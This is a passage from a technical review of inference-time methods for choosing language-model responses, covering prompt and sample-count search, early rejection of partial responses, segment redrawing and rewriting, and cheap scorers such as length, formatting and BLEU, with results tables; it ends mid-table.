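PSST pulls only the largest arm for each prompt because the same responses can be used to evaluate the smaller ones. A batch of 32 responses gives one trial of best-of-32, two of best-of-16, eight of best-of-4 and 32 of a single response. The responses can also be reused for every set of preferences, since changing the weight on helpfulness only changes how their scores are added up. Mahmud and colleagues say that without this sharing, the search could need more responses by a factor on the order of the number of preference sets times the largest N. With 27 preference sets and a maximum of 32 responses, that product is 864.

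All 32 single-response trials use the same query, so they measure a prompt's performance on that query well but don't show how it does on others.

Small budgets are a problem for PSST. In the first round, every prompt still has its 32-response arm, so pulling 25 prompts once takes 800 responses. A budget of 5,000 over ten rounds allows only 500 per round, so the published rule, which rounds the number of pulls down, gives zero. Mahmud and colleagues report results for budgets of 3,000 and 5,000, so their code presumably handles this case differently.

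### What the error bound guarantees

Mahmud and colleagues prove that the chance of PSST missing the best arm for any set of preferences falls exponentially as the budget grows. The best arm drops out only if at least half of the surviving arms look better in the same round, which becomes very unlikely with enough samples. The budget needed for a given level of confidence grows with the number of responses per pull and the number of prompts or preference sets. It is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the best arm and its rivals, so halving the gap quadruples the budget needed.

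The guarantee is weak at realistic budgets. For example, with 25 prompts, three sets of preferences and a maximum of 32 responses, the best arm might use 16 responses and beat the next best by 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The formula would then require about nine million responses for 95% confidence, while the experiments used 3,000 to 40,000.

The formula also sets a stricter standard than a developer needs. A prompt will usually have almost the same value with 16 responses as with 17. Because the gap is so small, the formula requires an enormous budget to identify the better option, even though choosing the wrong one does no real harm.

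### Ranking prompts on single responses first

To reduce the computation the search needs, Mahmud and colleagues first apply a top-K filter. The filter uses a fifth of the budget to generate single responses, split equally among the prompts, and keeps the K prompts with the best averages for each set of preferences. PSST then uses the remaining budget to search only those prompts, at every N. The filter's score is a prompt's average with one response, and the reference score is the prompt's value at the N the system will finally use.

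The experiments covered six environments, with N up to 32. Two were synthetic, and the others used mathematics problems, commonsense questions, Reddit posts to summarise, and the helpful and harmless queries. For the real tasks, ChatGPT-o3 wrote the lists of 20 to 48 prompts, and Llama 3.3 70B generated 128 responses for every pair of prompt and query, almost 17 million in total. The experiments reused these stored results instead of calling the model again. Each reported figure is an average over 200 runs, with the real queries reshuffled each time and a fifth of them held out for testing.

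With small training budgets, filtering matched or beat the full search on three of the four real tasks, but the full search had the best final performance in four of the six environments. Keeping only one prompt was competitive only on the commonsense questions and did clearly worse on summarisation. Mahmud and colleagues explain that the search got stuck with prompts that looked good on single responses but gained less than other prompts from additional responses.

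The table compares the filter with K = 4 against UCB (upper confidence bound) as the budget grows, using figures from their tuning runs on a fifth of the data. UCB always tries the arm with the highest optimistic estimate and never permanently rules out a prompt. The scores are average values after costs, so they can't be compared between environments.

| Environment | Keep 4, budget 3,000 | Keep 4, budget 40,000 | UCB, budget 3,000 | UCB, budget 40,000 |
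|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (vote) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Commonsense (vote) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Synthetic (vote) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Helpful and harmless (best-of-N) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Summarisation (best-of-N) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Synthetic (best-of-N) | 2.77 | 2.88 | 2.83 | 3.00 |

In the first, second and fourth rows, the filter saves responses early and loses nothing later. On summarisation, it is slightly ahead at 3,000 but behind from 10,000 on. The synthetic environments show only that such losses are possible, because Mahmud and colleagues built them to include prompts that do well with one response and worse with many.

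The summarisation result also suggests that the single-response average ranked some prompts wrongly, no matter how precisely the filter measured it. At a budget of 3,000, each of the 20 prompts gets 30 single responses, so an unlucky sample could easily eliminate a good prompt. At 40,000, each gets 400, which cuts the random error in its average to just over a quarter of its earlier size. If chance were the main problem, the filter should have caught up with UCB by then, but it fell further behind.

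A better cheap score would predict performance at the intended N. For majority voting, Liu and colleagues estimate how often a prompt leads to the correct answer to a question, p₁, and to the most common wrong one, p₂. The chance that the correct answer wins a vote of N is then approximately

Φ(√N × (p₁ − p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They estimated these frequencies from 40 samples for Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics. The best of five prompts changed twice as N rose from 1 to 1,000, and the formula identified it correctly at all 11 values of N they checked. The method needs repeated responses to the same question and an answer key, so it takes more work than averaging single responses, but it doesn't require running votes of a thousand.

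Liu and colleagues also tried asking the model which prompt suited each question, which took even less compute. Qwen2.5-7B picked the plain step-by-step instruction 99.7% of the time, so accuracy was almost the same as using that prompt for every question. Always choosing the right prompt for each question would have improved accuracy considerably.

### How much the joint choice is worth

Mahmud and colleagues report that IAPO beats optimising the prompt and the number of responses separately by up to 25%, and optimising only the prompt by up to 50%. The 50% figure is less informative because the prompt-only methods were versions of TRIPLE that used either one response or a random number of them, so much of the gain may come from generating a sensible number of responses. The comparison with separate optimisation, where the baseline was the filter that keeps one prompt, is a better test of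 whether the prompt and number need to be chosen together.

Both figures are also maximums, and they are percentages of a score with an arbitrary zero point. Summarisation scores are around 0.2, so a 25% improvement is about 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1.

All the real tasks used a single response model and a fixed list of prompts, so the results don't show how often rankings reverse with other models or among rewrites of one request. The 200 runs also reuse the same stored responses, so their error bars don't include variation from new prompts or responses.

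Another weakness is that the reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness were built on GPT-2 large, a 2019 model, and the same scores selected the best response and measured its quality. This could favour the wrong prompts, because a response can get the top score through error in the score rather than real quality. For example, two prompts might produce responses with the same average quality and a true standard deviation of 1, while the reward model's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the first prompt's responses and 1.5 on the second's. With 16 responses, the first prompt would appear to gain 1.97 from selection and the second 3.18, but the real gains would be 1.58 and 0.98. IAPO would choose the second prompt, which is worse. The voting tasks don't have this problem because they use an answer key.

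### Later work on prompts and sample counts

In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address misranking caused by chance. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, testing a prompt on ten questions gives a standard error of about 15 percentage points, larger than most differences between prompts. Their method, BudgetAPO, tries the starting prompt on 16 questions and uses the spread of the scores to decide how many questions each comparison needs. It then tests all candidate prompts on the same questions.

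With 250 calls to the response model, BudgetAPO averaged 63.5% over seven benchmarks and five models, against 61.5% for OPRO, the best rival method, and 59.0% for the starting prompt. GEPA, an optimiser with several stages of testing, returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of runs. IAPO's filter could borrow the idea of shared questions. It currently draws queries separately for each prompt, so one prompt may get harder queries than another. But BudgetAPO scores only one response per question, so it still selects prompts for a single response.

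*MO-CAPO* (2026) searches for prompts that offer different trade-offs between performance and token use, counting both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) addresses a related question about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's responses are. An arm in IAPO can include temperature, but IAPO's experiments kept it fixed within each task.

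The same conflict between one response and many arises when developers train the model itself. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) trained models specifically for best-of-N, and the models learned to mix their best responses with more varied ones. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how training a model to succeed at least once in k attempts can make it less likely to succeed on a single attempt.

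IAPO uses one prompt for all N responses, and an obvious extension would be to mix several. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried this with majority voting in a mathematics competition, giving different voters different reasoning strategies so that they would make different mistakes. It didn't work. The paper measures the problem of shared mistakes with an effective number of votes,

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

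where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two responses. At ρ = 0.3, eight responses are worth 2.6 independent votes. In Mahmud and colleagues' example, Prompt 1's errors have a correlation of 0.27, because they fall mostly on one query, so its ten votes count as about 2.9. Prompt 2's errors are uncorrelated and all ten votes count. In the competition, however, no change of prompt moved the score by more than about two points, while replacing a 20-billion-parameter model with a 120-billion-parameter one raised it by eight.

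## Stopping weak responses part-way: Speculative Rejection and its successors

Speculative Rejection scores each response when it is partly written, so unlike a prompt filter it can take account of luck in generation.

The method also uses idle memory. While a model generates text, the graphics processor stores intermediate results for every token in every unfinished response, so memory use grows as the responses get longer. Best-of-N has to reserve enough memory for all N responses at full length, and most of it is unused at the start. Sun and colleagues use that memory by starting far more responses than would fit in memory at full length.

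### Filling the memory, then thinning the batch

Speculative Rejection repeats a short cycle:

1. Start a very large batch of responses to the same prompt, possibly thousands.
2. Let the response model write until the memory is almost full.
3. Score each response so far with an ordinary reward model.
4. Stop the fraction α with the lowest scores, which frees their memory.
5. Continue with the rest until the memory fills up again.

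When no responses are left to write, the program returns the finished one with the highest score. The cutoff in step 4 is a quantile of the current scores:

r_cut = q_α(scores of all responses in the batch)

A response continues if it scores at least r_cut. If six responses score 2.9, 2.1, 1.4, 0.3, −0.6 and −1.9 and α is 0.5, the first three continue. A fixed cutoff would work badly because reward scores aren't comparable across prompts.

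For a full run, suppose that a processor has room for 64,000 tokens, every response is 1,000 tokens long, and α is 0.5.

| Responses in progress | Next stop | Tokens written since the last stop | Responses kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | token 64 | 64,000 | 500 |
| 500 | token 128 | 32,000 | 250 |
| 250 | token 256 | 32,000 | 125 |
| 125 | token 512 | 32,000 | 63 |
| 63 | token 1,000 | 30,744 | 1 |

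The total is about 191,000 tokens, 81% fewer than the million in a full best-of-1,000. Running that many responses in parallel would also take about 16 such processors. But one processor could run best-of-64 with only 64,000 tokens. Speculative Rejection therefore makes better use of hardware a developer already has, while a developer who pays by the token would pay about three times as much as for best-of-64.

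A high α removes many responses at once, so the run has few stops and is fast. A low α keeps more candidates and gives a higher final score, but takes slightly longer because the reward model has more text to score.

### How much it saves

Sun and colleagues first had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 1,000 complete responses to a single prompt, and used a reward model to score each one at token 256 and again at the end. The response with the highest final score had scored 2.92 at token 256. Stopping every response that scored below 2.92 at that point would have kept this response and, by their estimate, saved about 85.5% of the tokens.

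That estimate is hard to reconcile with a check at token 256. Every response already has 256 tokens by then, so responses of similar length would have to run to about 1,770 tokens each for the saving to be possible. The figure may count only the tokens after the check. It is also an ideal, because nobody knows the winner's partial score until the winner has finished.

The main test used prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions. With Llama-3-8B and the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, Speculative Rejection on one processor reached a reward that best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 processors to match (an N between 1,920 and 3,840). Sun and colleagues say that the gain varies with the pair of models. It was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose shorter responses fill the memory less often and so lead to fewer rounds of rejection.

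Part of the speedup may come from differences in software. Speculative Rejection ran on a custom program, while best-of-N used the standard generation function of a public software library. In a separate test that selected responses by the response model's own confidence, the speedup for Mistral-7B was unexpectedly large, and Sun and colleagues attribute some of it to inefficient code in that library.

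The table shows the length-corrected win rates against best-of-120 in percent, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and α at 0.5.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-960 | 68.1 | 60.3 | 51.6 |
| Best-of-1,920 | 76.3 | 61.1 | 53.1 |
| Best-of-3,840 | 77.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| Speculative Rejection | 73.3 | 77.9 | 58.8 |

Speculative Rejection's result for Llama-3-8B is better than its method can account for. The method approximates best-of-N with a large N, and a filter can't find a higher-scoring response than full best-of-N would find in the same batch. Yet it beat best-of-3,840 by 20 points, even though doubling N from 1,920 had made best-of-N slightly worse. Repeated checks may favour responses that are good throughout, which GPT-4-Turbo may value more than the reward model does. Differences between the two programs could also explain the result. Sun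 and colleagues don't investigate either possibility.

The paper gives no error bars, citing the cost, and argues that the gains are large and each is averaged over 100 prompts. With 100 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. The 77.9% win rate is more than five standard errors above 50%, but the 58.8% for the instruct version is less than two above.

### Why the best response may start badly

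A partial score can be wrong because the response may continue unexpectedly, or because a reward model trained on complete responses may score an unfinished one as if it were finished but too short. A response that begins by defining its terms or working through a special case can score lower at token 64 than a quick, shallow answer, even if it ends up much better.

A simple model shows how much of this is unavoidable. Suppose every token adds an independent random amount to the score and all tokens matter equally. The score after τ of L tokens then has a correlation with the final score of

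ρ = √(τ/L)

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to choose when to check. A correlation of 0.8 requires 64% of the text. If the scores are normally distributed, the partial score ranks a random pair of responses in the wrong order with probability arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. That probability is 33% after 25% of the text and 20% after 64%.

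In the worked run above, the first check comes at token 64 of 1,000, where the formula gives a correlation of only 0.25. The response that would finish best of the 1,000 responses is in the top half at that point about 80% of the time, so the first check discards it in about a fifth of runs, and three more checks follow. As before, losing the best response usually lowers quality only slightly, because others are almost as good.

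Under these assumptions no scorer could do better, since the later tokens haven't been written. Real correlations can be higher than the formula predicts when the opening largely determines the rest of the response. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a user asks how to hack into a bank account. A response that starts with a refusal scored 2.92 part-way and 8.19 at the end, while one that starts by explaining how hackers begin scored −1.88 and −0.50. Correlations can also be lower if the reward model scores openings inaccurately.

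Sun and colleagues expect the correlation to vary from prompt to prompt and suggest adapting α to it, but their method uses one α throughout. They don't report how often the filter keeps the response that would have ended up best. They could measure this by generating every response in full and checking which ones the filter would have stopped.

Responses that finish early may create another bias, because they are ranked by their final scores while longer ones are ranked by partial scores. If scores tend to rise as a response nears completion, as in the hacking example, a short finished response could raise the cutoff and eliminate a longer one that would have scored higher.

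### Checking inside each reasoning step

Cheshmi and colleagues apply the idea to mathematics, using a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. In ordinary beam search, the response model writes N versions of the next step, the reward model scores them, and the response model continues each of the best quarter in four new versions. Their method scores each version after its first 32, 64 or 128 tokens and finishes only the best quarter.

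They found a correlation of about 0.78 between the score after 32 tokens and the score at the end of the step, and above 0.9 after 64 tokens. These correlations are high partly because a step is short. By the square-root formula, which they say their data follow, a correlation of 0.78 corresponds to checking 61% of the way through the step, and 0.9 to checking 81% of the way through. The correlations are also weak evidence about the final answer, because a well-written step can lead to a dead end.

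The paper claims to reduce computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without any loss of accuracy, but its detailed results contradict this. The table shows the percentage of the 500 competition problems in Math-500 that two 3-billion-parameter response models solved.

| When the filter acts | Llama, N = 4 | Llama, N = 64 | Qwen, N = 4 | Qwen, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of each step | 46.2 | 51.4 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
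| After 32 tokens | 39.6 | 47.2 | 45.9 | 55.6 |
| After 64 tokens | 42.0 | 51.2 | 53.9 | 59.3 |
| After 128 tokens | 45.5 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 66.1 |

Checking after 32 tokens lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 7.7 points across all five values of N for both models. With N = 4, the search keeps only one candidate, so an accurate score matters most there. The search also selects candidates at each step using the partial score alone. Unlike Speculative Rejection, it has no later choice among several survivors that could make up for a mistake.

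The savings also varied. With 64 candidates and a check after 32 tokens, Llama used only 6% less computation than ordinary beam search. With four candidates and a check after 128 tokens, it used 88% less. The larger saving from a later check is surprising, because the model writes more of each rejected step. Cheshmi and colleagues explain that a weak step that passes the check often leads to a long continuation, so better filtering saves more computation than the later check adds.

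They attribute Qwen's gains to its long, exploratory reasoning, and say that early rejection makes room for new attempts in the search. But a later check isn't always safer. With Llama, N = 4 and a smaller reward model, accuracy on mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, was 40.4% with ordinary beam search, 38.5% with a check after 64 tokens, and 32.2% with a check after 128.

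Cheshmi and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance of discarding the best of N candidates:

P(best candidate rejected) ≤ (N − 1) × exp(−Δ²/(4σ²))

Here Δ is the best candidate's expected lead over its closest rival in the partial scores, and σ is the size of the random noise. If Δ grows in proportion to the text length and σ grows with its square root, the bound falls exponentially with the number of tokens read.

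The bound is rarely useful when N is large. With 64 candidates and a 5% risk, the lead would have to be 5.3 times the noise, but the best two candidates are usually close. The bound is also pessimistic because it counts every case in which a single rival overtakes the best candidate, even though the filter keeps a quarter of the candidates and the best one can still pass.

A more basic problem is that the proof assumes candidates' expected partial scores are in the same order as their expected final scores, so it doesn't cover a candidate that looks worse early on but is likely to finish best. Cheshmi and colleagues, who tested only mathematics, acknowledge that early rejection may fail where quality appears late, such as in creative writing and programming with backtracking.

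### Training reward models on unfinished text

The natural remedy is a reward model that has seen openings. Ideally it would estimate the value function, which is the average final reward over all the ways the response model might continue:

V(x, opening) = average of r(x, y) over complete responses y that begin with the opening

An ordinary reward model scores the opening of a response as it stands. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model trained as a value function would be much more accurate for deciding which responses to stop early.

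*From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) trains a reward model on partial responses, using a modified Bradley-Terry formula, so that its scores for openings agree with its scores for complete responses. Labelling the openings is a problem because the better response doesn't always start better. The method removes some partial training examples using a second, larger reward model that was trained on complete responses and agrees better with human preferences. It also gives less weight to examples where the two scores are close, which happens most often with short openings.

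The training method for such a model can matter a lot. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares several ways to train process reward models for a beam search that keeps four partial solutions at each step. With the same 1.7-billion-parameter base model and the narrowest search, accuracy on the Math-500 problems ranged from 54.8% with standard supervised training to 68.8% with the paper's own method, RSP. An existing 7-billion-parameter process reward model reached 74.8%. Tripling the continuations for each partial solution, from four to 12, raised RSP's accuracy by only 1.2 points, compared with the 14-point difference between training methods.

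These are accuracies of whole searches, so they show that better partial scores help but not how often a search keeps its best candidate.

Even a perfect value function ranks partial responses by the average reward of their completions, so it tends to stop those that usually end badly but occasionally end very well. Choosing prompts for best-of-N by the average reward of their responses has the same weakness.

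### Redrawing a segment instead of dropping a response

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, keep ordinary reward models and change where they read. Their method, CARDS, tries to stop only at natural breaks in the text. Language models tend to be confident in the middle of a phrase and less certain at the start of a new one, so CARDS ends a segment when the uncertainty about the next token passes a threshold. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy:

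H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of each possible next token v. CARDS also limits the length of a segment, for example to 32 tokens.

The response model writes one segment, and the reward model scores the whole response up to that point. If the score r reaches a target, CARDS keeps the segment. Otherwise it keeps the segment with probability

exp((r − target)/β)

and redraws it if it fails. At the published setting of β = 0.7, a segment that falls one point short has a 24% chance of staying, and one that falls two points short has a 6% chance. The target rises steadily through the response, because longer openings tend to score higher.

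CARDS therefore builds one response and rejects pieces of it, so there is no fixed set of candidates from which it could discard the eventual best one. It assumes that good beginnings lead to good endings. *TreeBoN* (2024), which presents a rival tree-search method, also identifies this assumption. In tests with Llama 7B, Li and colleagues found that scores at natural breaks correlated more strongly with final scores than scores at fixed intervals did. They conclude that an ordinary reward model approximates the value function at these breaks.

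The table shows how much work each method needed for 128-token responses. A model call is one pass through the response model, which produces one token for one response.

| Method | Response model calls | Reward model calls | Minutes per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 |
| Llama 7B, TreeBoN | 856 | 45 | 96.2 |
| Llama 7B, CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |
| Mistral 7B, best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 236.7 |
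| Mistral 7B, TreeBoN | 593 | 33 | 63.4 |
| Mistral 7B, CARDS | 548 | 27 | 48.4 |

CARDS took 68% less time than best-of-20 with Llama and 80% less with Mistral. GPT-4 also rated its responses slightly higher, at 6.28 against 5.80 out of 10 for Llama and 7.65 against 7.45 for Mistral.

The time comparison favors CARDS more than it appears to. The best-of-20 figures work out at about 55 milliseconds per call, which suggests that the 20 responses were generated one after another, whereas a developer would normally generate them in parallel. CARDS is hard to run in parallel because responses in a batch reach their natural breaks at different times. When Li and colleagues processed four prompts together and used the average uncertainty to place the breaks, the number of response model calls rose from 568 to 927 and the average reward fell from 12.2 to 9.7.

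### Rewriting the weak part of a response

Speculative Rejection throws away the good opening of a response along with its bad continuation. Pu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Regenerative Decoding*, present a method, SRD, that tries to save the opening. It ranks n partial responses by reward and gives each a score between 0 and 1:

u = 1 − rank/(n − 1)

where the best response has rank 0. At the default settings, SRD keeps a response if u is at least 0.5, discards it if u is 0.3 or less, and revises it if u is in between. With ten responses, it keeps five, revises two and discards three.

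To revise a response, SRD scores progressively longer openings of it, normally every 10 tokens, until the score first drops. If the scores are 1.2 at token 10, 1.8 at token 20 and 1.5 at token 30, it keeps the first 20 tokens. The same response model then rewrites the rest at a higher temperature. SRD ranks the new version against the other responses and keeps it only if it reaches the top group. If it doesn't, SRD may try again. Because any drop counts, however small, a brief dip in an otherwise good response can trigger a rewrite.

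Pu and colleagues prove that revision makes the search more efficient than rejection alone by a factor of

1 + ρ × p_M/p_H

In this formula, p_H is the share of responses that SRD keeps at once, p_M is the share it revises, and ρ is the chance that a revised response qualifies. On Math-500 problems with ten responses, the measured shares were 52% and 15%, and every revised response in the sample eventually qualified. This gives a factor of 1.28, which rises to 1.36 with 30 responses.

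The factor is less useful than it sounds. A response qualifies if it ranks in the top half of its batch, so about half of all responses qualify however good or bad the batch is, but a developer wants the best response. The calculation also leaves out the tokens used for revision.

Pu and colleagues tested this more directly by running SRD and a version without revision from the same initial drafts, on 50 problems for each batch size. The table compares the highest reward each found.

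| Responses in the batch | Average gain from revision | SRD higher | Rejection alone higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.36 | 46% | 18% | 36% |
| 20 | +0.28 | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| 30 | +1.29 | 52% | 24% | 24% |

SRD found the higher reward about twice as often as rejection alone did, which is unlikely to be chance. However, the average gain is clearly larger than its standard error (about 0.5) only at 30 responses. Pu and colleagues say that SRD keeps every response that rejection alone keeps and adds revised ones, so rejection alone should never find a higher reward. It sometimes did, and the reason may have been that a revised response took another one's place at a later check.

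Higher rewards hardly improved the answers. Setting both thresholds to 0.5 turns off revision, since no response can then fall between them. With Llama-3.1-8B and ten responses, SRD solved 54.0% of Math-500 problems without revision. With revision, it solved 54.4% and used 10% more tokens. The difference in accuracy is well within the variation between the paper's runs, one of which reached 56.7% with the default scoring interval.

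Pu and colleagues also report that SRD outperforms Speculative Rejection when few tokens are available, and matches best-of-N with far fewer tokens. They show these comparisons only in charts. Best-of-N can still do better when the budget is large.

Token counts leave out scoring time, which takes up a larger share of the total as the number of responses grows. With ten responses, SRD took 7.2 seconds per problem, of which scoring took 1.3. With 100 responses, it solved 64.0% of the problems and took 29.8 seconds per problem, of which scoring took 13.5 seconds, writing the first drafts 11.0 and rewriting 5.1.

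More aggressive rewriting didn't help. When SRD wrote ten revisions of each borderline response and kept the one with the highest reward, it used 76% more tokens and solved 52.4% of the problems.

On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Pu and colleagues found that comparing a revision with its own earlier version worked better than ranking it against the whole batch (32.4% versus 29.7% correct). They take this as a sign that global rankings are unreliable when the reward model is noisy. But the percentages fit a test of 148 questions, so the difference would be only four correct answers. Guessing among four options would score 25%.

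Pu and colleagues warn that rewriting gives a reward model's biases more influence than selection does. Best-of-N can only choose among responses the model would have written anyway, while SRD repeatedly rewrites text until the reward model scores it highly enough. If the reward model gives higher scores to long or confident responses, SRD will push towards them.

### Harmful requests

Few of these methods have been tested on whether they keep responses harmless. The paper on Speculative Rejection uses the hacking question only as an illustration, and neither Cheshmi and colleagues nor Pu and colleagues used a harmlessness benchmark. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) does cover helpful and harmless text, using a reward model of 304 million parameters to choose among partial responses.

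Li and colleagues tested CARDS on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 200 from SafeRLHF. The table shows the attack success rate (lower is better), which is the percentage of requests for which GPT-4o judged the model's response harmful.

| Method | Llama 7B, AdvBench | Llama 7B, SafeRLHF | Mistral 7B, AdvBench | Mistral 7B, SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 100 | 96 | 71 | 85 |
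| Best-of-20 | 95 | 93 | 67 | 88 |
| TreeBoN | 95 | 92 | 75 | 90 |
| CARDS | 93 | 91 | 63 | 82 |

CARDS had the lowest rate in every column, so scoring partial text did not make these models less safe than best-of-20 did. Some of the differences are only two points, about the size of the standard error. TreeBoN, which also scores partial responses, did slightly worse with Mistral than no selection, though this could also be due to chance.

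None of the methods made either model safe. Llama 7B answered nearly every harmful request, so there were few refusals for the reward model to select. Both models are small and older, and the results may not carry over to newer ones that refuse most such requests.

The hacking example is also an easy case for early scoring, because one response refuses in its first sentence and the other starts to help. The first check would probably give a high score to a response that opens with a warning and then gives the instructions, and a low score might stop a response that opens with general background before it gets to its refusal. Speculative Rejection would still score the remaining responses in full, but by then they might all be harmful.

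## Scores without a reward model: length, word overlap and the model's confidence

Most of the filters described so far score candidates with a trained reward model. A developer can instead use the length of a response, the words it shares with a reference response, or the probabilities the response model gave to its own words. These scores need no human ratings and very little computation, but none of them measures quality directly.

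Suppose a user asks how many days February has in a leap year, and the response model writes two responses:

- Response A: "February has 29 days in a leap year."
- Response B: "Great question! The calendar is a fascinating topic, and leap years come around every four years. In a leap year, February has 28 days."

Response A has 8 words and is correct. Response B has 24 words, most of them padding, and its answer is wrong. It also puts "28 days" in bold.

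### Length

Counting words ranks Response B first, by 24 to 8. Preferring the longer response has some merit as a general rule, because longer responses often contain more information and people tend to choose them. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that always picking the longer response matched the human choice 65.1% of the time in a sample of 889 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Two strong reward models matched it about 77% of the time, so length alone gave more than half of their advantage over guessing.

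Reward models learn this preference from their training data, and can learn it too strongly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by using reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models against reward models on three datasets: WebGPT (general questions with long answers), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped responses by length into 20-token ranges and compared rewards within each range before and after training.

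They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

R = 1 − |length/L − 1|

where L is a target length. Finally, they tried a simple filter that generated eight responses from the original model and kept the longest. The win rates below are against single responses from the original model, with OpenAI models as judges.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after reward-model training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
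| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training on length alone reproduced nearly all of the improvement in win rate. Filtering by length worked on only one of the three datasets, even though its responses on WebGPT and RLCD were longer than those of the model trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that training does better because it includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which discourages repetition, so the model has to find more descriptive ways of writing at length. The filter picks the longest of eight ordinary responses, which may just be the most rambling.

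On WebGPT, judges chose the longest response only 48% of the time, no better than chance, although the length filter would also have looked effective if measured by reward score alone. Among eight responses to the same prompt, length had a correlation of 0.72 with the reward. Under the normal model used earlier, the longest of eight would therefore score about one standard deviation above average, which is 72% of the gain from choosing by the reward model itself.

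The order in which the target-length formula ranks the February responses depends on the target. If the target is 10 words, Response A scores 0.8 and Response B scores −0.4. If it is 20 words, Response A scores 0.4 and Response B scores 0.8. Any target below 16 words puts the correct response first, but to choose one, the developer has to know roughly how long a good response should be. It is safer to use length only to remove empty or excessively long responses, and to rank the rest with another score.

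### Formatting

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of formatting on scorers' choices. They took responses with a feature such as bold type or a list, removed the feature, and had several scorers compare the two versions. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 200 pairs in which the scorer chose the version with the feature, counting ties as half.

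| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic (8B) | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 75.0 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| FsfairX (8B) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias (8B) | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 |

All five scorers usually chose the bold version, so the bold type in Response B would probably help it. Zhang and colleagues treat choosing the formatted version 50% of the time as ideal, which may be too strict, because bold type and lists can make a response easier to read. But readability can't explain why FsfairX chose the emoji version 15% of the time and Skywork-Critic 97%. If a filter used FsfairX to approximate GPT-4 Turbo's scores, it would tend to discard the emoji-filled responses that GPT-4 Turbo would have picked.

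These biases are easy to introduce and hard to remove. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data without lists, and it chose the version with a list 51% of the time. The figure rose to 77.5% when 0.7% of the training data consisted of added examples in which the response with a list was always the better one. Other researchers retrained FsfairX to reduce several biases, but the resulting model, OffsetBias, has a stronger bias toward lists than the original.

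These scorers date from 2024 or earlier. A developer can measure a newer scorer's bias in the same way, or avoid much of the problem by removing the formatting from every candidate before scoring and restoring it in the highest-scoring one.

### Word overlap with a reference response

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) is a formula that researchers designed for judging machine translations. It compares a response with one or more reference texts by counting the words and short phrases they share. With the usual equal weights, the score is

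BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word phrases, and so on up to four words. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. BP, the penalty for short responses, is 1 if the response is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the response's length and r is the reference's.

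If the reference for the February question is "In a leap year, February has 29 days," then all 8 of Response A's words occur in it, ignoring capitals and punctuation. So do 6 of its 7 two-word phrases, 4 of its 6 three-word phrases and 2 of its 5 four-word phrases. Its BLEU score is (1 × 6/7 × 4/6 × 2/5)^(1/4), or 0.69. Response B's matching shares are 7/24, 5/23, 4/22 and 3/21, for a score of 0.20. BLEU ranks the correct response well ahead, mainly because Response B's padding shares few words with the reference.

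But BLEU gives no special weight to the word that determines whether the answer is correct. The wrong response "In a leap year, February has 28 days" scores 0.71, slightly more than Response A, because it follows the reference's word order.

Chang and colleagues tested BLEU on the same Chatbot Arena comparisons, using references written by other language models because the prompts have no official answers.

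| Scorer | Agreement with the human choice |
|---|---|
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
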